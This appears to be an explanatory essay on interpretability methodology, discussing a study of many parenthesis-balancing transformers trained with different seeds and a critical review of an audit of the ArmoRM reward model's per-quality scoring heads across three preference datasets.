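The networks in the 55% group gave almost identical answers, so they don't seem to have been guessing. They called a conflict string balanced if it began with "(", and about 55% of the conflict strings began with ")", which explains the figure. They could not have used this rule on ordinary strings, because it gets half of the unbalanced ones wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on the kind of string they trained on. All 18 networks in the group were trained without weight decay.

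The researchers conclude from the two main clusters that networks follow one rule or another rather than a mixture. This fits the one-layer networks well. But 147 of the 180 deeper networks scored above 0% and below 90%, and only three of the 270 networks classified every conflict string as unbalanced.

Changing only the random starting weights, or only how the training data was shuffled, often moved the score on the conflict strings by 10 points or more, and in the most extreme cases by over 90. Two engineers who each trained one network with the same code could have reported opposite conclusions about whether transformers learn to check nesting.

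We can estimate how many networks are enough. If *n* networks with different seeds all learn the same rule, then with 95% confidence the share of seeds that would learn something else is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If every network tested succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate across seeds is 95% for one network, 45% for five and 18% for 15. We therefore learn almost nothing about other seeds from a single success. Redwood examined one parenthesis classifier, and Casper published one network per puzzle. Casper's number transformer already has two competing explanations, and nobody has tested either on a retrained copy.

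### Predicting the rule from inside

Li and colleagues also tried to predict, without using any conflict strings, which rule a network would follow. They looked for attention heads that tracked violations. A violation is a position where the string so far has more ")" than "(". They counted a head if its attention separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contained both.

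Among the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% went on to label more than half of the conflict strings correctly. But 32% of the networks that did this well had no such head. None of the one-layer networks had one.

In one test, a network's depth, width and weight decay predicted whether it was a nesting network even better than its attention heads did. The researchers fitted their predictors to 150 networks and used them to identify the nesting networks among the other 120. The training settings gave an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the attention heads. When the researchers instead held out every network with a particular depth and weight decay, the AUC fell to 0.54 for the settings, about the same as guessing, and to 0.73 for the heads. The attention heads were therefore more useful for kinds of network that the predictors had not been fitted to.

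A head that predicts a rule doesn't necessarily help carry it out. The researchers made all the heads spread their attention evenly and reran the conflict strings. Networks with heads that attended to violations became worse at checking nesting, as expected. But another common type of head, called "sign-matching", attends to violations only if the string ends in one, and otherwise attends to the remaining positions. Networks with these heads became better at checking nesting.

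Li and colleagues conclude that an internal sign can predict a rule while working against it. But they found this effect when they classified heads by their behaviour on the conflict strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings, as they had for the predictions, evening out the attention tended to make networks with either type of head worse at nesting. About a quarter of the sign-matching heads behaved differently on the two kinds of string, so the two results are partly about different heads.

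Evening out the attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, even where it greatly changed the answers to conflict strings. An investigator who ran the ablation only on ordinary strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Interventions on cracks in the wall network should likewise include photographs in which the chalk cross and the label rule disagree.

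The researchers published all 270 networks, and *Patterning* (2026) has reused some of them. For a new design, the engineer has to train the extra copies, test each one on conflict inputs and report the scores separately, because an average of 50% could come from ten networks that all answer at random or from five that check nesting and five that count.

### One reward model, three data sets

The same network can look very different on different test data. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built a reward model called ArmoRM that gives each answer 19 separate scores, for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, before combining them into one. They took a reward model trained on yes-or-no preferences, froze it, and fitted one linear output, or head, for each quality to existing ratings. The heads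 are therefore linear probes on a network trained on a single yes-or-no label.

In 2026 an independent audit tested the heads one at a time. It measured how often each head gave the higher score to the answer people preferred, where guessing would be right half the time. On 800 pairs from hh-rlhf, a data set of human preferences published by Anthropic, only one head passed. On RewardBench, 17 passed, and on pairs from HelpSteer2, another data set, 18 did.

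HelpSteer2 has separate human ratings for five qualities, which allowed a more precise test. The auditor selected pairs of answers that differed by at least two points on one quality and by at most one point on each of the others.

| Head | hh-rlhf | HelpSteer2, overall | HelpSteer2, pairs chosen for that quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
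| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

The verbosity head clearly measures verbosity, though its 39% on hh-rlhf didn't show this. The figure for complexity is based on only 35 pairs. The auditor concluded that the test, not the heads, caused the failure on hh-rlhf, because answers in that data set differ in many ways at once.

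The general point is sound, but the contrast between one head and 18 is exaggerated. The audit's stated pass mark was 65%, and four of the five heads in the table scored below that on the overall HelpSteer2 pairs, so at most 14 heads passed there. On hh-rlhf, at least three of the heads that failed still scored 57% to 61%, clearly better than chance.

Some of the head names are also wrong. The audit reports results for heads called "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness", but the model's documentation, *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, lists none of them. The one head that passed on hh-rlhf was "readability", and the only readability head in the documentation's list rates computer code. Either a score for code happened to match people's preferences in conversations, or the result belongs to another head.

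HelpSteer2 is also less independent than was assumed in the audit. Wang and colleagues fitted the five heads in the table to ratings from HelpSteer2's predecessor, HelpSteer, which covers the same five qualities. Good results on HelpSteer2 therefore show only that the heads work on new answers rated in a similar way.

The audit's own probes had a different flaw. They predicted from ArmoRM's activations whether each head's score would be above or below its median, and were right 74% to 92% of the time. The auditor took this as evidence that the model had learned something real for each head. But each score is a weighted sum of those activations, so a linear probe should predict it almost perfectly whatever the head measures. The probes probably fell short because the auditor had first reduced the activations to their 50 largest principal components, which discards any part of a score that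 depends on smaller ones.

Length may explain why so many heads failed together on hh-rlhf. Wang and colleagues found that most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity. If people preferred the shorter answer in most of the 800 pairs, heads for different qualities would all fall below 50%, as the five in the table did. That could easily happen in hh-rlhf, where some people chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one, which may be a brief refusal. The audit used the first 800 pairs, so it may have tested mostly helpfulness pairs or mostly harmlessness pairs if the file lists one kind before the other.

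ArmoRM corrects for length before it combines the scores, by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

adjusted score = score − λ × verbosity score

Wang and colleagues chose each λ so that the adjusted score was uncorrelated with verbosity on one reference data set, UltraFeedback. The audit tested the heads without this correction. Repeating the audit with the adjusted scores would show how much of the disagreement is due to length. Measuring the correlation between those scores and verbosity on all three data sets would show whether a correction fitted to one data set works on the others.
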